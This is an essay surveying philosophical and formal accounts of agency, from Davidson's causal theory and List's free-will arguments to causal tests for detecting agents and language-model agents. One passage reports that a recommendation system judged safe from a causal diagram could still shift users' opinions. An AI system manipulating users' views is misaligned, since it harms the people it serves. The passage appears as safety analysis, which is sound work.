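However, this solution makes the view much less perspectival than it sounds. If having a perspective consists in being organised in a certain way, biologists can discover it as they discovered the valves of the heart. "Agency depends on the agent's perspective" then means that agency depends on how the agent is built. Our interests still influence which kinds of organisation we choose to call agents, but that doesn't make the organisation itself any less objective.

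Winning would object that a thing's boundaries depend on a perspective too. But he also says that an agent doesn't need a perspective on where it begins and ends. A dog that chases its own tail, for example, can still be an agent. In a living body, the quality checks could set the boundary, since they treat some things as parts of the system. A robot that made choices but never checked its own parts would be an agent in Winning's sense but would have no boundary of this kind. Either an outsider would have to draw one for it, or it would have a boundary that doesn't depend on a perspective.

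### Could the regress be harmless?

Interpretationists hold that being an agent means being open to a certain kind of interpretation, such as Dennett's intentional stance. They can easily avoid the regress of observers by saying that an agent has to be *interpretable*, whether or not anyone interprets it. The chain from Ann to Ben to Cath then never starts, because no actual interpreter is needed.

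Interpretationists could also try to accept a loop, in which Ann is an agent from Ben's perspective and Ben is one from Ann's. Money is somewhat similar because its value rests on agreement, but people existed before money did. If only agents can interpret, neither Ann nor Ben can interpret the other first. Interpretationists could borrow Winning's solution and say that Ann and Ben are already real patterns, organised so that they can interpret things before anyone counts them as agents. The loop would then be harmless, but only because this organisation doesn't depend on how anyone interprets them.

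The regress therefore refutes only the view that every agent needs an actual observer other than itself. Abel and colleagues can also avoid the regress, since a system could count as an agent relative to a reference frame that nobody has adopted.

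## A person raising an arm: reasons, brain causes and levels of description

Suppose a woman at a meeting raises her arm to vote for a new roof. On the causal theory of action, the movement is an action because her own beliefs and desires caused it in the right way. If a muscle spasm had lifted her arm along the same path, the movement would have been something that happened to her. The difference lies in the movement's causal history, which scientists could in principle trace, and doesn't depend on any actual or possible interpreter.

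Donald Davidson set out the classic version in 1963. As Di Nucci explains in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Davidson thought a reason consists of a desire, or something like it, for actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The woman wants to vote for the roof and believes that raising her arm will do so. She may have wanted a roof for months, so the desire alone doesn't explain why her arm goes up now. Davidson said the cause is the onset of one of these states, such as her realising that a raised arm will now count as a vote.

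An action can be intentional under one description but not under another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you intentionally turn on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar. You didn't alert the burglar intentionally, even if turning on the light and alerting the burglar are the same event. This doesn't make action relative to an observer, because the description that matters is the one in your own belief, not an onlooker's.

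### The climber

The phrase "in the right way" is hard to define. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he didn't loosen his grip intentionally.

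In another well-known case, a man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew at least acts, since he is driving the car, and only the match between his plan and the result is a fluke. The climber doesn't act at all, so his case is more serious for a theory of agency. Davidson was pessimistic about solving it. He suggested that the causal theory states only what is necessary for an action, not what is sufficient for one.

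Schlosser, in *Bending it Like Beckham*, defends a repair that requires the mental state to cause the movement in virtue of its content, meaning what it is about. The climber's desire was about loosening his grip, but the nervousness it produced wasn't. The same nervousness would have loosened his grip if a loud noise had caused it.

The difficulty is that ordinary actions also involve steps without content. Between the woman's intention to vote and the rise of her arm, signals travel down nerves and muscle fibres contract, and these events aren't about voting. Schlosser answers that this objection confuses levels of explanation. In everyday psychological terms, her intention causes her to raise her arm with no step in between, whereas the climber's nervousness counts as an intermediate step because it is a psychological state.

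But suppose that the climber's desire had set off a spasm in his hands without making him feel anything. We couldn't point to an intermediate state in everyday psychological terms, and he still wouldn't have let go intentionally. Schlosser could say that the content of the desire didn't cause the spasm. He would then have to explain what it takes for content to cause a movement, in a way that includes the vote but excludes the spasm, which looks about as hard as the original problem.

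Philosophers are still proposing solutions. *An attempt at a general solution to the problem* (2024) starts with skilled performance and extends its answer to perception and intentional action. Technology also raises new cases. Yashin's *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* (2025) discusses devices that let people control a machine with their brain signals.

Di Nucci thinks philosophers should stop trying to repair the theory. In his view, the climber's case troubles us because the climber has no control over his hands, and we may not be able to tell from a movement's history whether someone controls it. He prefers Harry Frankfurt's idea of guidance. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and do nothing to change them. The car is still under his guidance because he is ready and able to intervene.

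Experimenters could test for guidance by nudging the woman's arm as it rises and seeing whether she corrects for it. But her pupils also adjust when the light changes, and that isn't something she does. Frankfurt therefore distinguishes guidance by a person from guidance by a mechanism that can't be identified with her. This distinction requires an account of what makes a mechanism's guidance the person's own, which is much of what a theory of agency was supposed to provide.

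### What the brain does first

The causal theory also requires mental states to cause movements, and some neuroscientists have doubted that conscious intentions do. Benjamin Libet asked people to make a simple movement whenever they felt the urge, while he recorded electrical activity in their brains. A build-up of activity known as the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before they were aware of the urge. Libet concluded that people don't consciously start their movements.

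But his participants had no reason to prefer one moment to another. Schurger and colleagues later tested a model in which the timing in such cases depends on when random fluctuations in brain activity cross a threshold. The woman at the meeting has a reason to raise her arm when the chair calls for votes, so Libet's result may not apply to her.

A more general worry, which doesn't depend on timing, is that if some state of her neurons was enough to raise her arm, her intention seems to have played no part in causing the movement. The philosopher Christian List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, replies that a cause is something that makes a systematic difference to its effect. Suppose any of a thousand slightly different patterns of firing could have carried her intention to vote, and pattern 412 actually did. Without pattern 412, one of the others would probably have occurred and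 her arm would still have gone up, but without the intention it would have stayed down. By this standard, the intention is the cause, and pattern 412 is too specific to be one.

A neuroscientist could object that the whole set of a thousand patterns makes the same difference as the intention, and that this set is a fact about neurons. List replies that a realistic physical system has infinitely many possible states, and so uncountably many sets of states, but any language has only countably many finite expressions. Almost all of the sets therefore have no definition in physical terms, and List thinks it would be highly exceptional if the set behind an intention had one.

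List's counting argument is correct, but psychological properties may be among the exceptions. Almost all real numbers also lack a finite definition, yet π and the square root of 2 have one. List has shown that a translation from psychology into physics isn't guaranteed, but one could still exist.

### Agency without physics

Some philosophers, including Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard, think we can understand agency only from the practical standpoint of someone deciding what to do. If they are right, no scientific theory could explain agency. Critics object that this view doesn't explain how anyone controls her movements in a world where other events cause all of them.

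List agrees that agency doesn't appear in physics, but he thinks it is real at the level of psychology, which scientists study. He compares agency to unemployment, which doesn't appear in quantum mechanics either, but that is no reason to doubt that unemployment exists.

Suppose he asks one taxi driver to take him to Victoria Station and, the next day, asks another to take him to King's Cross. Both succeed. It would be extremely hard to say in physical terms what the two journeys have in common, but easy once we suppose that each driver understood the request and meant to carry it out. Dennett argued in much the same way that Martians who saw only particles would miss something about a stockbroker. List (2022), in *Mechanical Choices*, turns the point into an argument for realism:

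1. The human and social sciences can't do without treating people as agents who choose between options.
2. Treating people this way is consistent with the rest of science.
3. If a science can't do without something, and it is consistent with the rest of science, we are entitled to regard it as real, as we do electrons.

### Two physical states and one state of mind

The claim about consistency needs defending, because List thinks an agent must sometimes have more than one option really open to her. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the state of the world long before the meeting settled whether the woman's arm would go up. List (2011) used a simple model in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* to argue that her options could still be open.

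In a still smaller version, only two physical histories are possible. State s1 always leads to t1, in which the woman's arm is up, and state s2 always leads to t2, in which it is down. In both s1 and s2, she has just heard the chair call for votes, she has the same beliefs and desires, and she hasn't yet decided. The two states don't differ psychologically, so we can call them both M.

| | First moment | Next moment |
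|---|---|---|
| Physical history 1 | s1 | t1 |
| Physical history 2 | s2 | t2 |
| Psychological history 1 | M | Arm up |
| Psychological history 2 | M | Arm down |

List defines determinism as follows: any two possible histories that match up to some moment also match from then on. The physical histories meet this condition because they differ from the start. The psychological histories don't, because both begin with M and then diverge. The same world is therefore deterministic at the physical level and indeterministic at the psychological level.

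The model assumes that a person's psychological state can't differ unless something physical differs too, and that more than one physical state can produce the same psychological state. These assumptions allow the psychological histories to branch but don't guarantee it. If her arm were up in both t1 and t2, M would have only one outcome. Whether real psychology branches is therefore an empirical question, and List accepts that a successful deterministic psychology would refute him.

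### Who chose the coarser description?

The obvious objection is that M has two outcomes only because someone decided to ignore the difference between s1 and s2. We could give a toaster two outcomes in the same way, though no one thinks it has a choice. If we describe toasters only by make and colour, a working one and one with a blown fuse are in the same state, and pressing the lever can lead to either toast or untoasted bread.

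Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, support the objection with the example of a video game. A player thinks she can bring about either of two outcomes. But the code is already in a state that leads to only one of them, although a different state would have looked the same on her screen. If she found this out, she would conclude she had never had a real alternative. Cyr and Gilley think the openness in List's model likewise exists only because the psychological description leaves so much out.

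List replies that the psychological description isn't an arbitrary choice, since the human sciences can't explain what people do without it. This answers the toaster example, because no one needs to classify toasters by colour to explain how they make toast. He adds that it would be ad hoc to assume that the level of the brain determines what is really possible. He and Marcus Pivato have shown that there could be an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, with no bottom level to determine this. That possibility is coherent, but it doesn't help his argument if our world has a bottom level.

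The reply works well against the charge that agency depends on an observer. Someone has to decide to ask a psychological question, but that decision doesn't determine whether M settles the outcome. List borrows the linguist Angelika Kratzer's argument that "can" always means "can, in view of" something. You can fly to Paris in view of the timetable but not in view of your bank balance. Similarly, only t1 is possible in view of s1, while both outcomes are possible in view of M. A physicist and a psychologist can accept both statements, so they aren't giving opposite answers to the same question.

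It is less clear that being open in view of M is what people care about when they ask whether they could have done otherwise. Cyr and Gilley can accept everything List says about M and still point out that the woman was actually in s1. They argue that List can say she could have kept her arm down only if he lets either the past or the laws of nature vary, which older defences of free will already did. Others have tried to show that physics limits her options at the psychological level too. Gebharter (2019) tries this in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, using a probabilistic model built on assumptions List is committed to. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* presents an "atomic slit case", in which physical information bears on what an agent can do.

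The human sciences may also not need options to be open in List's sense. Economists distinguish the dishes on a menu from the few that a diner actually considers, and List takes this as evidence that their theories refer to real options, not just imagined ones. But a dish can be available in the sense that the waiter would bring it if the diner ordered it, even if the distant past had determined that she would order soup. List rejects this weaker sense of "could have" because it also applies to someone with an obsession so strong that she could never try to do anything else. That is a good reason to think that blaming someone requires a stronger sense, but it doesn't show that predicting lunch orders requires one too.

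List's argument therefore supports agency better than it supports open alternatives. We have good reason to think that the taxi drivers have beliefs and intentions that explain where they go. A causal theorist can agree and still think that, given the past, the drivers could not have gone anywhere else.

### Potter's defence of agency

Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, also wants to show that agency fits with science, but he rejects determinism instead of trying to reconcile agency with it. He defines an agent as something that can choose what it does and control how it does it, guided by its own goals or reasons. He treats agency as a matter of degree. Someone who steals bread because it is the only way to feed her family has less control over the situation than someone who steals it for fun.

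Potter discusses three features of agency that critics often call unscientific, the first of which is control by the agent as a whole and not just by its parts. Using evidence from thermodynamics and systems biology, he sets out eight criteria and argues that a system meeting all of them would cause its own actions without anything mysterious being involved. If he is right, biologists could check whether an organism meets the criteria, although someone would still have to justify using these criteria rather than others.

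Potter then considers whether purposes and mental states affect behaviour. He combines recent neuroscience with philosophical work on causation to argue that causes in the brain include large-scale patterns, processes that extend over time, and what signals mean to the organism. He concludes that behaviour depends mainly on this meaning, not on the particular biochemical details that carry it at any moment. This is close to List's point about pattern 412, and a reductionist could again reply that the meaning is just a complicated physical property.

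The remaining feature is the ability to do otherwise. Potter argues that modern physics doesn't support the view that the past settles our choices, and he argues against determinism in classical physics too. If he is right, s1 itself could lead to either t1 or t2, and Cyr and Gilley's objection wouldn't arise. But his account then depends on physics in a way that List's doesn't. List points out that quantum mechanics may not be the final theory, and that on some interpretations hidden variables determine the outcomes that look random.

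Open outcomes also raise a problem about luck. If the woman could have kept her arm down with everything about her exactly the same, her vote for the roof may seem to be chance. List answers that having options is different from being random. She can raise her arm because she favours the roof, even though she could have done something else. Potter draws on neuroscience, psychology and decision theory to model deliberation in which more than one action is physically possible and the agent has enough control over which one she takes. Both answers explain how her choice can reflect her reasons, but they don't as easily explain why she voted *rather than* keeping her arm down, if exactly the same reasons could have come before either.

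Potter thinks that agency is real and that science can explain it, but he doesn't find it everywhere in biology. Some biologists say that developing organisms actively and purposively control their own development. Potter compares this claim with the wider evidence from developmental and evolutionary biology and concludes, in agreement with critics such as DiFrisco and Gawne, that it is poorly supported if taken literally.

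## A mouse on ice: formal tests for agents, and how the verdict depends on the variables chosen

On the causal theory of action, the woman at the meeting acts because her reasons make her arm go up. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have turned a related idea into an experiment that doesn't require knowing her reasons. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently.

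They contrast a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. If customers became less willing to pay, and the firm knew it, the firm would charge a different price. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and water would get past it.

### The mouse and the cheese

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of slipping to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

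A mouse that heads right can get the cheese by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when the cheese is on the left. Its chance of success is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse heads left, its chance of getting the cheese is only 0.30, so a mouse that knows its surroundings will head right. Experimenters can change the ice or where the cheese usually is and see whether the mouse chooses a different direction.

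| Chance of landing on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The row with the treacherous ice and the cheese usually on the right is the most informative, because the mouse has to head *away* from where the cheese probably is to reach it. A mouse that just ran towards the cheese would get this case wrong.

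Kenton and colleagues draw the situation as a causal graph, with arrows from the mouse's choice to its position and from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Each variable also has what they call a mechanism, which is the rule that sets it, such as "three times out of four, the mouse lands on the side it chose". They don't mean a set of organised parts, like the heart or a chaperone. The mouse's mechanism is its rule for choosing, and experimenters can discover it without knowing anything about the mouse's brain.

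To find out which rules depend on which, experimenters change one rule, hold all but one of the others fixed, and check whether that one responds. The mouse's rule for choosing responds to changes in the ice and the cheese, but the ice doesn't respond to changes in the mouse's rule. In a causal chain with no agent, none of the rules responds to any other.

Further experiments show what the mouse is trying to achieve. Suppose the experimenters hand out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, then it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Suppose instead that they carry the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. If it then stops adjusting to where the cheese usually is, it must have been adjusting because of what its choice would achieve. Like Craver's test for the parts of a mechanism, this method uses interventions,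 but it tests for adaptation instead of parts.

The mouse has to be able to find out about the changes, so experimenters would keep each new arrangement in place for many trials and record what the mouse does once it has finished learning. If they changed the ice for a single trial without warning, even a clever mouse would make the wrong choice.

### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their method labels every decision and every goal correctly under certain assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best available option, which real mice and people don't. Another is that *only* decisions respond to other rules in the way that the mouse's choice responds to the cheese. This assumption excludes anything that adapts to the results of its own behaviour without being an agent. So the proof shows that experiments can find agents if adapting in this way is what distinguishes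 them, but it gives someone who doubts that definition no reason to accept it.

The method can also miscount agents. It counts a person and a robot assistant as one agent if they share a single goal. Some AI systems also have an "actor", which picks actions, and a "critic", which scores them. A detailed model of such a system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains one.

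Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on this definition but treat agency as a matter of degree. They require a system to act towards some objective, to represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and to adapt when that connection changes. A thermostat fails because it can't adapt. A robotic gripper that adjusts its grasp when a finger becomes less responsive has some agency, and a person who can abandon a whole strategy has more. They add that this is independence in choosing *means*. Unlike Barandiaran and colleagues, they don't require a system to have goals or norms of its own.

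### Agent or device?

An observer who can only watch the mouse needs a different method. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of predicting what a thing will do: treating it as a device, which follows a rule linking inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which has a goal and usually makes the best move towards it. The observer first gives the two equal probability, then uses Bayes' rule to favour whichever predicts the behaviour better.

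Suppose a creature on a narrow path takes ten steps east, towards some food. An agent model gives each of these steps a probability of 0.9. A model of a device that moves at random gives each one 0.5. The odds in favour of the agent are then

(0.9 / 0.5)¹⁰ = 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357 to 1

But the creature might be a device that heads east with probability 0.9 wherever the food is. The device model predicts the ten steps exactly as well as the agent model does, so the odds between them are even, and more steps east won't change that. If someone moves the food to the west, the models make different predictions. Three steps west would then favour the agent model by (0.9 / 0.1)³ = 729 to 1, and three steps east would favour the device model by the same amount.

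The verdict also depends on what the observer believed beforehand. Someone who first thought the eastbound device was a thousand times more likely than an agent would still favour the device by about 1.4 to 1 after three steps west, but would favour the agent by about 59 to 1 after five. With enough of the right evidence, observers who began with different beliefs will come to agree.

Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle moving around a simulated grid with four coloured balloons. The balloons were the possible goals, and the possible devices reacted only to what was in front of them and to their own last move.

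| What the triangle did | Better explained as | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Went in circles for 25 steps | A device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | An agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | An agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | A device | 12 to 1 |

They also had the triangle follow the walls. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn" predicts its path better than saying that it wants to avoid them. This is an exact version of the comparison that separated Dennett's stockbroker from the lectern, between treating something as rational and using the best description that leaves out beliefs and desires. For a thermostat, the two still do almost equally well. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, even the part that picks a move without looking ahead is far easier to describe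 as wanting to win than as a long list of numbers.

### When the same path gets two verdicts

In another trial, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon, turned back, and went to the green one. This path favoured a device over an agent by about a trillion to one when the agent model allowed no changes of goal, but the same path favoured an agent by about 700 trillion to one when the model allowed occasional changes.

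The two verdicts aren't equally good, so their disagreement is weaker evidence than it seems that agency depends on the observer. The model that allows changes of goal predicts the path far better than either the device model or the stricter agent model, which anyone can check by comparing the probabilities they assign to it. An observer who considered only the stricter model has overlooked an explanation, like an astronomer who never thought of elliptical orbits.

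How to account for computing time is a harder problem. Any agent can also be described as a device with a planning program inside it. If the observer ignores the program's running time, the device description is longer than the agent description by at most the length of the program. If the observer penalizes devices for computing time but doesn't penalize agents for planning, then, as Orseau and colleagues point out, everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating with a larger penalty on descriptions of agents' goals, but no experiment on the triangle could show how much larger it should be. The size of the penalty matters most in close cases, such as the thermostat.

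Kenton and colleagues have two objections to this approach. First, when a system makes only one choice between left and right, "right" is already about as short as a description can be, so describing a goal can't shorten it. Second, the method uses only what a system actually does, so it could wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. The second objection matters for the eastbound creature, because we can find out whether it has a goal only by moving the food.

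Like *Discovering Agents*, *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) offers an alternative to comparing predictions. It proposes checking whether a system's physical workings are consistent with its having beliefs and acting on them rationally. But McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that every system has at least one consistent interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, and they say that most have many. Some of these are trivial. If we credit a rock with a goal it will reach no matter what it does, everything it does is perfectly rational.

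Requiring an interpretation that fits one system and no other doesn't help. McGregor and colleagues show that a system has such an interpretation exactly when its behaviour involves no chance, so a rock could qualify while an animal that hesitates at random would not. They accept all this because they regard the interpretation as an optional stance and leave open whether a true agent needs something more.

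### Four properties and four choices

Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no test could avoid such choices. Starting from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency, they list four properties and say what one must choose before checking for each.

| An agent must | So an observer has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Be an individual | A boundary | A person using a stick, with or without the stick |
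| Be the source of its own actions | A set of causal variables | A wall that moves because a wrecking ball hits it |
| Have a goal | What counts as a meaningful goal | A broken thermostat "trying" to set the room to 20 degrees |
| Adapt its behaviour to the goal | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs |

They expect the conclusion to hold whatever the exact definition of an agent. Their argument is philosophical, without a formal definition of a frame or a proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

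Abel and colleagues' argument about goals relies on a well-known result in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by rewarding them. Any behaviour is consistent with the hypothesis that the system values nothing, because every action would then be equally good. Researchers therefore need a further principle to decide which goals to take seriously, and Abel and colleagues call the choice of principle arbitrary.

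Having to prefer some hypotheses over others does not show that goals are relative to a frame. The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese gives us reason to expect it to turn left when the cheese moves, while the hypothesis that it values nothing is merely consistent with the turn. Scientists in every subject prefer hypotheses that predict the evidence. They need such a preference even to study a falling stone, because infinitely many curves fit any finite set of measurements of its fall. If that need made goals relative to a frame, it would make gravity relative to one too.

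### The thermostat and its makers

Abel and colleagues say that in some cases one plausible set of causal variables reveals an agent and another shows that there isn't one. Of their claims, this comes closest to the radical view that a thing's status depends on a standpoint. They don't give an example, but *Discovering Agents*, which they rely on, contains a possible one.

Suppose someone replaces the heater in a house with a cooler. The thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by the causal test it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat, so a model that includes the designers contains an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning. Training would have produced a different program in a different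 environment, but the finished program can no longer change.

These verdicts are opposite, but one is about the thermostat alone and the other is about the thermostat together with its makers. They therefore don't show that agency depends on the observer, just as a piano's need for a pianist doesn't show that musical ability depends on the listener.

Including the makers has odd results. Commenting on zac_kenton's (2022) AI Alignment Forum summary, also called *Discovering Agents*, the researcher Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts. Tom Everitt, who worked on the theory, answered that people would have evolved different reflexes in another environment, so he attributes the decision behind the reflex to evolution. Few biologists would want to count evolution as an agent. Everitt also hoped to define "proper agents", which can adapt without being redesigned, retrained or re-evolved.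 People would qualify, but he thought an ant probably wouldn't. Desmond draws a similar line when he asks whether natural selection or the organism settled what the organism does.

Kenton and colleagues give another example, in which the system stays the same and only the choice of variables changes. A designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a workshop builds it, and its readings are either correct or not.

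- Someone who includes all three variables finds that the blueprint is a decision and that correct readings are its goal.
- Someone who leaves out the blueprint finds that the thermometer itself is the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer.
- Someone who leaves out the readings finds that the blueprint is a decision and that a certain kind of thermometer is its goal.

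All of these descriptions are reasonable and contain an agent, but the choice of variables affects where the decision and the goal appear.

A poor choice of variables can hide an agent. If experimenters record only which way the mouse heads and what colour the walls are, they will find no sign of a goal. Kenton and colleagues say that their method finds a decision only if the model includes the goal or a step on the way to it. The experimenters would therefore be wrong to conclude from these variables alone that the mouse isn't an agent.

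Omissions from a causal diagram can also have practical consequences. Some researchers proposed a safer recommendation system that would aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, not actual clicks. They concluded from a causal diagram that it would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues found that this depends on where the model of the user comes from. If engineers build it from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predictions and therefore the system's behaviour. The system could still influence people even though the diagram left out this connection.

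### What counts as changing a rule

Carey's main objection is more serious. To use the test on a real system, someone has to decide which of the system's features belong to its rule for choosing and which are ordinary variables, and Carey doubts there is an objectively right way to decide.

Suppose engineers train a program to find cheese on a grid where it can see the cheese before it moves, and then stop it from learning. If someone moves the cheese, the program goes to the new place. Its rule has changed if the rule was "go right", but not if it was "go to the cheese you can see". People can agree about every movement and still disagree about whether the rule changed. Abel and colleagues make the same point about adaptivity in general.

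Everitt replies that repeated trials provide a natural way to separate ordinary variables from rules. The variables, such as where the cheese is today, change from one trial to the next, while the rules stay the same over many trials. By this standard the program's rule hasn't changed. The answer still depends on what someone counts as a trial, but that is a choice of timescale, like the one that affects whether a bacterium seems to be heading anywhere.

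One can also avoid the question by saying *what* a system adapts to. The program adjusts when the cheese moves, but not when the ice becomes so slippery that it usually lands on the wrong side. A mouse that learns can adjust to both. These facts hold however one divides rules from variables. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh suggested something similar in 1963 when he wrote that every system is adaptive with respect to something, and that what matters is what it is adaptive to. Abel and colleagues quote this passage in support of frame-dependence, but it makes adaptivity a relation between a system and a kind of change, as weight is a relation between a body and a planet, and that relation doesn't need an observer.

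### A test with three levels

Brett Kagan and colleagues object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the perspective. They want a test based on what happens inside a system, and they propose three classes in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*.

- A Class I system responds only to its present input and has no memory. Their example is a simple thermostat.
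- A Class II system also responds to its past, but always by the same rule. Their example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received.
- A Class III system changes its own rule as a result of what it has done. Their example is a memristor that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity.

In symbols, if *I* is the input, *R* the response and *T* the rule that turns one into the other, a Class III system obeys

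*R*ₜ = *T*ₜ(*I*ₜ) + noise

*T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ)

where *G* describes how each response alters the rule. In a Class II system, *T* never changes. Kagan and colleagues think that only Class III systems can be agents, but they don't claim that all of them are. The test can therefore rule a system out, but it can't show that anything is an agent.

They simulated all three examples, driving each with a regular signal, and plotted output against input. The thermostat produced fixed straight lines. The ordinary memristor kept tracing the same loop, a sign of memory. The adaptive one traced a loop that gradually shifted. When they sped the signal up from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second, the adaptive memristor became more sensitive, while the ordinary one settled at a constant level.

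The simulated devices really do differ, but sorting devices into classes still involves choices. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" to mean control that is always fully on or fully off. A thermostat that starts the heating at 19 degrees and stops it at 21 has a simple memory, since at 20 degrees its setting depends on whether the room has been warming or cooling. A model that leaves out the gap between the two temperatures will put this thermostat in a lower class. The thermostat that Kagan and colleagues simulated is simpler still, because it switches at regular intervals whatever its input is.

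The line between Class II and Class III raises Carey's problem again. The ordinary memristor's resistance changes with use, which Kagan and colleagues treat as a change of state under a fixed rule. In the adaptive memristor, they treat changes in sensitivity as changes to the rule itself. But these changes also follow fixed equations, so someone could count the sensitivity as part of the device's state and put the device in Class II. The methyl groups on *E. coli*'s receptors allow the same choice, because we can call them a record of the cell's past or a change in how it responds.

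So the hierarchy also needs something like a reference frame. It can still be useful, because anyone who gives the same adaptive memristor the same signal will see the loop drift. But if needing a frame kept an account of agency from being objective, the hierarchy wouldn't be objective either.

### Is it like velocity?

The term "reference frame" comes from physics, which suggests a reply to the objection. Suppose a passenger walks towards the front of a train at 5 kilometres an hour while the train travels at 100. At ordinary speeds, physicists convert between frames by subtraction:

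velocity in the new frame = velocity in the old frame − velocity of the new frame

The passenger moves at 105 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and at 25 relative to a car driving alongside at 80. Some facts are the same in both frames. She is moving 5 kilometres an hour faster than the train, and she will stumble if the train brakes hard.

Even if the choice of frame is arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues hold, the verdict within a frame may not be, and it may describe more than the person who chose the frame. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes a similar position. Its tests for agents depend on which variables and time horizons a researcher chooses, but it calls this dependence "not an arbitrary observer effect" because it compares systems only under matching choices.

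For the comparison with velocity to hold fully, there would have to be a way to convert verdicts from one frame to another. With causal variables, this is possible in one direction. Suppose the designer chooses a Celsius blueprint 90 per cent of the time, and the workshop builds what the blueprint shows 95 per cent of the time. Someone who leaves out the blueprint will find that the thermometer is in Celsius with probability

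0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

But nobody can tell from 0.86 alone how often the designer chose Celsius or how often the workshop followed the blueprint. A designer who chose Celsius 95 per cent of the time, with a workshop that followed the blueprint 90 per cent of the time, would give the same figure.

In physics, conversion between frames works in both directions, and no frame is better than another for describing steady motion. But the larger set of variables contains everything in the smaller one, so the two are more like a detailed and a rough map of the same town. In this respect agency depends less on a frame than velocity does, because someone who gets a different verdict from a rough model can often correct it by adding detail.

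The comparison also requires something that stays the same across frames. zac_kenton expects that merging variables into coarser ones will usually preserve whether a system contains any agents, though not how many. The thermometer and actor-critic examples both fit this, but he has no proof. The mouse and the coloured walls show that it can hold only for sets of variables that keep enough information about what the agent is trying to do.

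Choosing what counts as a meaningful goal, or as enough adaptation, is unlike choosing a frame of reference in physics. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) warns that verdicts based on the intentional stance may vary with the level of agency an observer assumes. But two observers who assume different levels are like two drivers, one of whom calls a car fast at 100 kilometres an hour and the other only at 200. They can agree on the speed of every car, and converting between frames won't settle what "fast" means.

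## A language-model agent: whether coherent behaviour is enough

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. Engineers turn one into an agent by connecting it to tools, giving it a task, and feeding the result of each action back to it before it chooses the next. Suppose someone asks such an agent to find out why a program crashes. It reads the files, writes a plan, changes a line and runs the tests. When the tests fail, it undoes the change and tries something else, and an hour later the program works.

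Dennett's intentional stance applies easily here. "It is trying to fix the crash" is much shorter than a list of the agent's commands, and it lets us predict that the agent will look elsewhere if a file is missing. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agency as a profile of several capacities, such as representing the surroundings, planning and learning from results, each of which comes in degrees. A language-model agent has more of these capacities overall than a robot vacuum cleaner, though people still set most of its goals. That alone doesn't rule out agency, since a gardener who plants what a client asks for is still an agent. But it is less clear whether anything inside the network corresponds to the goal of fixing the crash.

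### Unity of purpose

Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that our view of what goals are affects what else we should think an agent needs. Instrumentalists about goals think that to have a goal is to show a certain pattern of behaviour. Realists think a goal is a representation inside the system that the system uses to work out what to do.

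An instrumentalist can credit the agent with the goal of fixing the crash only if its actions fit together well enough for that goal to make sense of them, so attributing the goal already requires coherence. A realist, however, could find two goal representations in a network with nothing to make them work together. For the realist, coherence is therefore a further fact, and something in the system has to produce it. Shea concludes that realists should also require some unity of purpose for agency.

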